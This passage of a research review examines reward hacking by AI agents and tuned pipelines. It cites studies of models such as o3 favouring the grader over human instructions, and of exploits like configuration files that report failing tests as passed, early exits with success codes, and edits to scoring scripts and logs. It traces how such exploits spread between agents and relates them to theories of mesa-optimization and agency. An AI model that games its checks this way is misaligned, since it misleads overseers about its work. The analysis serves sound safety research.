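OpenAI's models showed a similar pattern, from 0.9 percent for GPT-4o to 11.8 percent for o3. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against attributing such differences to scale, because training, prompts and architecture also vary between models. Rogero cites more direct evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who tested o3 in cases where human instructions conflicted with what the grader would reward. The model favoured what the grader would reward more strongly as training progressed.

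Thaman's results also show that the exploit rate depends on the shortcuts available in the environment as well as on the model's tendency to take them. Protecting the scoring files, checking each step and restricting file access reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success hardly changed (83.2 and 82.8 percent).

However, hiding the criteria did not always help. In longer chains of tasks, exploits rose sharply at the fifth step, the first where the evaluator used data the agent could not see. Thaman suggests agents turned to shortcuts when they could no longer check their own work.

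### Exploits that pass between agents

An outer search often shows the proposer its earlier winners, so one exploit can influence later proposals. Hu and colleagues studied a related process in September 2026. They trained small open models on documents about three ways to fool a test program, then used reinforcement learning on hard programming problems with a faulty evaluator. Of the two resulting models they used as sources, one usually added a configuration file that reported failing tests as passed, and the other usually ended the test program early with a success code.

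The researchers then gave other models some of a source's passing programs from different tasks as references. The table shows how often, in percent, some of these models wrote a confirmed exploit after seeing ten references.

| Model | Configuration file | Early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
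| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Sources that had received only one of the two kinds of training caused almost no exploits. The programs in a model's prompt can greatly change the probability *p*, so *p* is not a fixed property of the model. The configuration file may have spread more easily because it looks like ordinary test infrastructure. GPT-5.5's low rate was not stable either. It wrote an exploit in 24.9 percent of the cases where its first program failed and it received error messages.

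Hu and colleagues also derive when an exploit spreads along a chain of agents. Suppose a small share *x* of passing programs are exploits, and each agent sees *m* of them. The chance of seeing one exploit is about *mx*. If the agent copies it with probability θ and otherwise solves a fraction *u* of tasks honestly, the next share is approximately

$$x_{\text{next}}\approx\frac{m\theta}{u}\,x.$$

With five references and a 10 percent chance of copying, the share of exploits grows by a quarter per step if agents solve 40 percent of tasks honestly. It shrinks by more than a third if they solve 80 percent, because honest programs then crowd out the exploits. In one experiment on hard tasks, the early-exit trick became more common along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents after the original source had left, and the comments justifying it became more persuasive.

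A similar process would make it hard to estimate a proposer's exploit rate from a search's archive. Suppose a model writes exploits 1 percent of the time until the first one appears, and 50 percent of the time afterwards. A search of 100 proposals would then produce about 19 exploits on average, compared with one if the rate had stayed at 1 percent. To estimate the initial rate, a developer should use the proposals written before any exploit entered the prompt.

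A model that writes plans can also lead another model to write exploits. When one of the trained sources wrote plans for other models to implement, Llama-3.3-70B produced exploits on up to 40.9 percent of problems, compared with none when an ordinary model wrote the plans. A developer who looked only at the code would blame Llama-3.3-70B rather than the model that wrote the plans.

In another test, a model combined programs from four agents into one answer, using their pass-or-fail results. Exploits rarely survived in the combined answer if an honest agent's program had also passed. Honest work can tie with an exploit on a pass-or-fail score, whereas the formula for *k* proposals assumes that the exploit scores higher.

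Hu and colleagues did not test an outer search, and they trained their sources in a setting designed to produce exploits. Their results show that exploits can spread, but not how often one would arise and spread in an ordinary search.

### Why stronger models can have smaller gaps and more elaborate exploits

On SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Rogero calls the evidence on how often stronger models cheat mixed, but finds that they use more sophisticated exploits. These results are compatible because capability affects both honest work and exploits.

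Suppose a model tries an honest solution first and succeeds with probability *h*. If it fails, it finds an exploit with probability *f* and is willing to use it with probability *w*. Then

$$P(\text{exploit})=(1-h)\,f\,w.$$

Here are invented values for two models that are equally willing to use an exploit:

| Task | Model | Honest success (*h*) | Finds an exploit (*f*) | Willing to use it (*w*) | Exploit rate |
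|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Weak | 20% | 10% | 50% | 4% |
| Easy | Strong | 90% | 60% | 50% | 3% |
| Hard | Weak | 2% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Hard | Strong | 30% | 60% | 50% | 21% |

The stronger model uses fewer exploits on the easy task because it rarely needs one. On the hard task it uses far more, since it often can't solve the task legitimately but can usually find another way to pass. Its exploits may also be more elaborate, because it can carry out more complicated plans.

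The altered tests in *ImpossibleBench* set *h* to zero, which removes the stronger model's honest advantage. Thaman's harder tasks reduced *h* without adding new shortcuts, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 1.8 percent, although that change alone could be due to chance. SpecBench's gap mostly measures honest programs failing hidden tests, so it falls as models become better programmers.

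Models also differ in how willing they are to use exploits. GPT-5.5 rarely copied them at first even though it is a capable programmer, while many of the small open models may have been unable to recognize or use them. The formula also leaves out models that use an exploit before trying to solve the task honestly, as o3 sometimes did in Thaman's tests. A fairer comparison would give the stronger model harder tasks, so that both models solved the same share honestly, and then measure how often each one used an exploit.

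## Whether such gaming shows an emergent optimizer

A search may return a compiler that memorizes its tests, or an agent whose edits disable a detector. Whether the whole system has then become an optimizer with its own goal depends partly on what "optimizer" means. Researchers have defined "optimizer" and "agent" in several ways, and the same pipeline can qualify under one definition but not another. In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail still counts finding an exact definition among its core problems.

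### Four definitions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The definition concerns internal structure, not results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because only its designer did any searching.

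"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the outer process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If the base optimizer produces a model that runs its own search, that model is a mesa-optimizer, and its criterion is the mesa-objective. The paper mainly discusses gradient descent and neural networks, but the terms also apply to automated search over multi-component systems, where the outer search is the base optimizer and the evaluator's score is the base objective.

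A developer could call a tuned pipeline a mesa-optimizer only after finding a process inside it that generates alternatives and ranks them by some objective. The memorizing compiler has no such process, since it only looks up stored outputs. Other pipelines have one by design, before any tuning, as the company's pipeline would if it drafted five answers and kept the one its checker rated highest. The developer could show that an optimizer had emerged only by finding a search process or an objective that nobody wrote and that the inner model did not already have.

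Behaviour alone can't establish that an optimizer has emerged. Hubinger and colleagues use "behavioral objective" for the objective an observer could infer from a system's behaviour, and they point out that even a brick has one, because it always succeeds at behaving like a brick. Saying that a pipeline acts as if it wanted a high score is therefore a weak claim.

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objects that this definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. A selection process can try many options, get a score for each and return the best, while a control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses sensor readings to correct its course during its only flight. A plant also achieves complicated results through control, with no apparent representation of a target.

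An outer search is a selection process, as its log of scored candidates shows. To test a finished pipeline for control, a developer could disturb it partway through a task, for example by removing a passage it needs, and see whether it recovers. Many agents would recover, but that would only show control over the task. To show control over the score, the developer would have to change the score while leaving the task alone, for example by changing the judge's preferences.

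Selection and control can also occur together. Demski notes that a clever search contains a controller, because each evaluation uses resources and the search must choose its next trial well. ReASearch, in which a language model decides what to test next, is a clear example. Demski also suggests that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of system. When people measure generalization error, they view a search from outside and ask how its single output performs in the world.

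*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through, the program still reaches the same answer. Billiard balls do not qualify, because moving one ball changes where they come to rest.

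The matching test for a tuned pipeline is to undo part of the tuning and see whether the system recovers. If a developer deletes the best version during a search, the search will usually find another version with a similar score, so the running search qualifies as an optimizer. The finished pipeline does not, at least with respect to its own prompt, because it won't restore a line that the developer deletes from that prompt. The search is also easy to redirect, since a new scoring function will lead it to different pipelines.

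This standard is easy to meet, since even a ball rolling into a valley meets it weakly. Flint also declines to say which part of a system does the optimizing and compares the question to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, note that this leaves open where the agent ends and its environment begins. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the chances of reaching it are

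$$\begin{aligned}\text{choosing right:}&\quad 0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70,\\ \text{choosing left:}&\quad 0.25\times0.9+0.75\times0.1=0.30.\end{aligned}$$

If someone changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two results swap. A mouse that learns of the change, for instance through repeated trials, will start going left. A toy mouse that always turns right does equally well before the change but doesn't adapt to it, so it isn't an agent.

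For the company's pipeline, the equivalent change is to reverse the judge's preference, so that longer answers win 40 percent of comparisons instead of 60. A finished pipeline will usually keep writing long answers and lose more often, while a search that continues under the new judge will start selecting versions that write short ones. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where they count the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

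A pipeline that contains a language model may be an exception. If a note in its input explains the judge's new preference, the model may shorten its answers without retraining. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually adapt once they know about such a change, and this pipeline would too. But the model could probably do this before tuning, so passing the test would not show that tuning had created an agent.

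| Definition | Outer search while it runs | Finished pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Searches internally for a high score on its own objective | Yes, by design | Only if one of its parts runs such a search |
| Controls an outcome by correcting its course | Partly, when it chooses its next trial | Often for the task, but not necessarily for the score |
| Returns to its target after a disturbance | Yes, within limits | Not after a change to its prompt or code |
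| Would adapt if its actions had different effects | Yes | Usually not, unless the inner model learns of the change |

### Selection on a faulty score

The simplest explanation of gaming involves no new optimizer. A search that scores many candidates imperfectly and keeps the one with the highest score will produce false gains however it generates the candidates, as happens in random hyperparameter search.

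"Overfitting" is too narrow a term for this explanation, because many exploits keep working on fresh examples. "Selection on a faulty score" covers those exploits as well as overfitting. Selection explains why a search keeps an exploit, but not how often the proposer writes one. Blind edits are a poor explanation for the memorizing compiler, or for the extra gaming in the Darwin Gödel Machine's tool-use runs with a visible detector.

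These cases suggest that the proposer uses information about the evaluator. They are evidence against a purely blind search, but they don't show that anything emerged at the level of the whole system, because the proposer is one part of the system and may have had this ability from the start.

### The outer loop as an optimizer by construction

A second explanation is that the system contained an optimizer from the start, because someone built the outer loop to be one. The loop searches through candidates and has an explicit objective in its code, so it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. Gaming then shows how strongly the loop optimizes, not that an optimizer has emerged.

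Hubinger and colleagues define the outer alignment problem as the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended, and the inner alignment problem as the gap between the base objective and a mesa-objective. A validity gap is an outer alignment problem. A pipeline that earns a top score through an exploit has done what the base objective rewards, so the exploit is not evidence of a separate objective inside the pipeline.

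One measure of an optimizer's strength, which Demski attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is how small a target it hits among all the possibilities. An outcome with probability *q* under blind choice is a target of log₂(1/*q*) bits. If proposals are independent, making *k* of them raises the chance of any outcome by at most a factor of *k*. Selection among 100 proposals therefore contributes at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

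Suppose blind edits would produce a certain exploit once in a million proposals, making it a 20-bit target. A blind search over 100 proposals would return it in at most one run in 10,000. If a real search returned it in nearly every run, the 13 bits not supplied by trying 100 proposals would have to come from elsewhere, such as the proposer's knowledge or the feedback it received between rounds. Gaming therefore depends on the combined strength of the proposer and the selection rule, and also on the evaluator, since a strong search against a sound evaluator would produce good pipelines.

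This explanation and the first are compatible because one describes what selection does to imperfect scores and the other classifies the process that does the selecting.

### A combination with a goal that no part was given

The third explanation is that the parts together acquire a goal that none of them had. Hubinger and colleagues offer biological evolution as a loose analogy. Evolution selects for reproductive success, and most organisms, such as plants, only follow rules of behaviour that evolution favoured. Humans also plan, often for ends other than reproduction. An outer search might similarly find a pipeline whose parts jointly plan for a high score, or for something that usually accompanies a high score.

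A weaker version needs no planning. Suppose that after tuning, the company's retriever favours passages that are easy to quote, the writer fills answers with quotations, and the checker sends back any answer without them. No part has the goal of pleasing the judge, but together they correct departures from the style the judge prefers. This is control in Demski's sense, and it could arise from edits that the search kept one at a time.

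This pipeline controls the number of quotations, not the score. If the judge began to penalize quotations, the checker would still require them, and the score would fall. A combination of components can therefore have a target that nobody planned without tracking what its evaluator rewards.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues against treating a combination of AI systems as a single agent. It proposes developing advanced AI as a collection of services, including services that develop new ones. Each service would perform a task with limited scope, time and resources. Even if every service is a rational agent, there is no standard way to combine their preferences into a single set. Services can also compete or criticize each other's proposals, and a user can consult one service and then its rival.

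Drexler also argues that strong optimization can make a system safer, because abilities that don't serve the task detract from performance. An excellent race car, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers. This works when the task has clear limits and the objective penalizes resource use and side effects. A search that scores a pipeline only by the judge's verdict penalizes neither, so it doesn't automatically have this protection.

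The report does not rule out the third explanation. Drexler warns that connected services may develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and sees no sharp line between agents and other systems. The report uses "tropism" for a tendency of a whole system that arises from local incentives, such as an economy's tendency to improve its technology without having a will of its own. The company's quotation loop would be a small tropism.

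Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubts that bounded services would remain the dominant form of AI. Ngo's main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that competes with a unified agent. Many complex tasks do not divide neatly, and a system that coordinates services for arbitrary tasks would need broad knowledge and long-term plans. If that coordinator had goals, it could use the services to pursue them. Companies would also have reasons to remove people from the process once human involvement no longer improved the results.

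Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services. The dispute would then be about whether such a design could compete, and the exploits in current pipelines can't settle that question.

Another of Ngo's points applies more directly to tuned pipelines. Drexler's proposal requires each service to have a specific, known task. Otherwise, Ngo writes, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service. A search over a whole pipeline weakens this condition, because it keeps any change to any part that raises the final score. After tuning, a component labelled "checker" may mainly enforce a style. This makes unplanned combinations of components more likely than in a pipeline where developers test each part on its own task, but it doesn't show that such combinations pursue the score.

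Flint places optimizing systems between Drexler's services and goal-directed agents. A face-recognition program is a service but not an optimizing system, and a tree is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent. A running outer search fits this middle category, so it is more than a bounded service, but this doesn't make the pipeline it produces an agent.

### A frozen pipeline and a running loop

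How to fix an exploit depends on whether it is in a frozen pipeline or a running loop. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before an agent settles on its policy from changes made afterwards. The search can adapt to a new judge if the company installs it before the search selects a pipeline, but replacing the judge after the pipeline is frozen leaves the prompts and code unchanged.

Removing a bad line from a frozen pipeline is a lasting repair. But if the search keeps running against the same evaluator, it may bring the line back or find another exploit, so the company has to fix the evaluator too.

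Some systems fall between the two. Drexler separates the developers, the training system and the agent it produces, but notes that these levels can merge. They partly merge in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the agent that gets scored also writes its successor. In the main run of AIDE², a fixed agent wrote all the rewrites, so the levels stayed more separate.

A frozen pipeline can also contain a feedback loop, in which an agent with fixed prompts and weights attempts a task many times, receives the test results each time and revises its work. The agent can then discover an exploit after the outer search has ended. OpenAI's o3 found exploits in single runs with no outer search. Anyone who calls a pipeline frozen should therefore specify whether its memory and access to feedback are fixed, as well as its prompts, code and weights.

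### Three tests of the explanations

The first two explanations make nearly the same predictions about a frozen pipeline, so the tests mainly distinguish them from the third. The last column lists the predictions for a combination that pursues its score.

| Test | Selection on a faulty score | Outer loop as the optimizer | Combination that pursues its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the search | Exploit stays | Exploit stays | Exploit stays while it pays |
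| Close the exploit | A new one appears only if the search resumes | Same, and sooner with a stronger search | The frozen pipeline finds another |
| Give the pipeline unscored work with the evaluator in reach | No more interference than before tuning | Same | Interference increases |

One test is to stop the search and check whether the exploit still works. Researchers have done this often, because any new evaluation of a finished candidate includes that check. For example, the constant replies that fooled a model judge also worked on instructions that the search had never used. This persistence is weak evidence for any of the explanations. As Hubinger and colleagues note, a trained model's output no longer depends directly on the base objective, so a frozen exploit should persist whether or not the pipeline has a goal.

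The company could run a more informative test by telling its frozen pipeline that the judge now penalizes padding, without asking for shorter answers. If the pipeline keeps padding, the exploit is probably a fixed habit. If it stops, some part of the pipeline is responding to what the judge rewards. The company should run the same test on the starting version, because the inner model may have responded this way before tuning. The studies of prompt searches against judges described earlier did not include this comparison.

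When a search restarts after a repair closes an exploit, a new exploit is not evidence of an emergent optimizer, because we should expect ordinary selection to produce some. Suppose the repair reduces the share of proposals that are exploits from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. By the earlier formula for *k* proposals, a search over 100 proposals will still return an exploit 18 percent of the time.

The existing evidence covers only parts of this test. BenchJack found new exploits after a coding agent repaired the benchmarks, but it was designed to look for them. In Thaman's experiments, models rarely found replacements for the shortcuts that stronger protections closed, but the experiments tested individual models, not tuned pipelines. Sakana AI repaired its evaluator and ran a newer kernel search, but it also changed the language models.

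To test the third explanation, researchers could freeze the winner, close the exploit, and see whether the winner finds another. The memorizing compiler would fail, because it can only produce outputs already in its table. The result is harder to predict for an agent that contains a language model. The experiments described earlier with the Darwin Gödel Machine, AIDE² and SpecBench did not include this test.

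**Acting on the evaluator outside the scored task.** Selection can easily produce tampering that raises a candidate's score during a scored run. Agent 114's change to its log and AIDE²'s patch to a scoring script both took effect during scoring.

Selection explains some other kinds of interference less well. Suppose a version of the company's pipeline edits the judge's shared settings while answering an ordinary employee's question, and every version then scores 5 points higher. The ranking doesn't change, so the edit gives that version no advantage. If tuned pipelines repeatedly made such edits, direct selection for a higher score would not explain it. The inner model might have learned during its own training to tamper with evaluators, or the search might have kept the behaviour as a side effect of a useful change.

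The company could separate these possibilities by giving the same 1,000 unscored questions to the starting pipeline, the fully tuned pipeline, and versions with only one tuned part each. Each version would be able to edit a harmless copy of the judge's settings. Suppose the starting pipeline edits the settings on 2 questions and the fully tuned one on 30. If the version with only the tuned writer also edits them on about 30, the writer's new prompt is the likely cause. If every version with one tuned part stays near 2, the behaviour comes from a combination of parts.

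Even that result would not show that the combination has the goal of raising its score. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the company would also have to make the settings file stop affecting scores, give the pipeline a chance to learn this, and see whether the edits stopped. None of the pipeline searches described earlier included either experiment.
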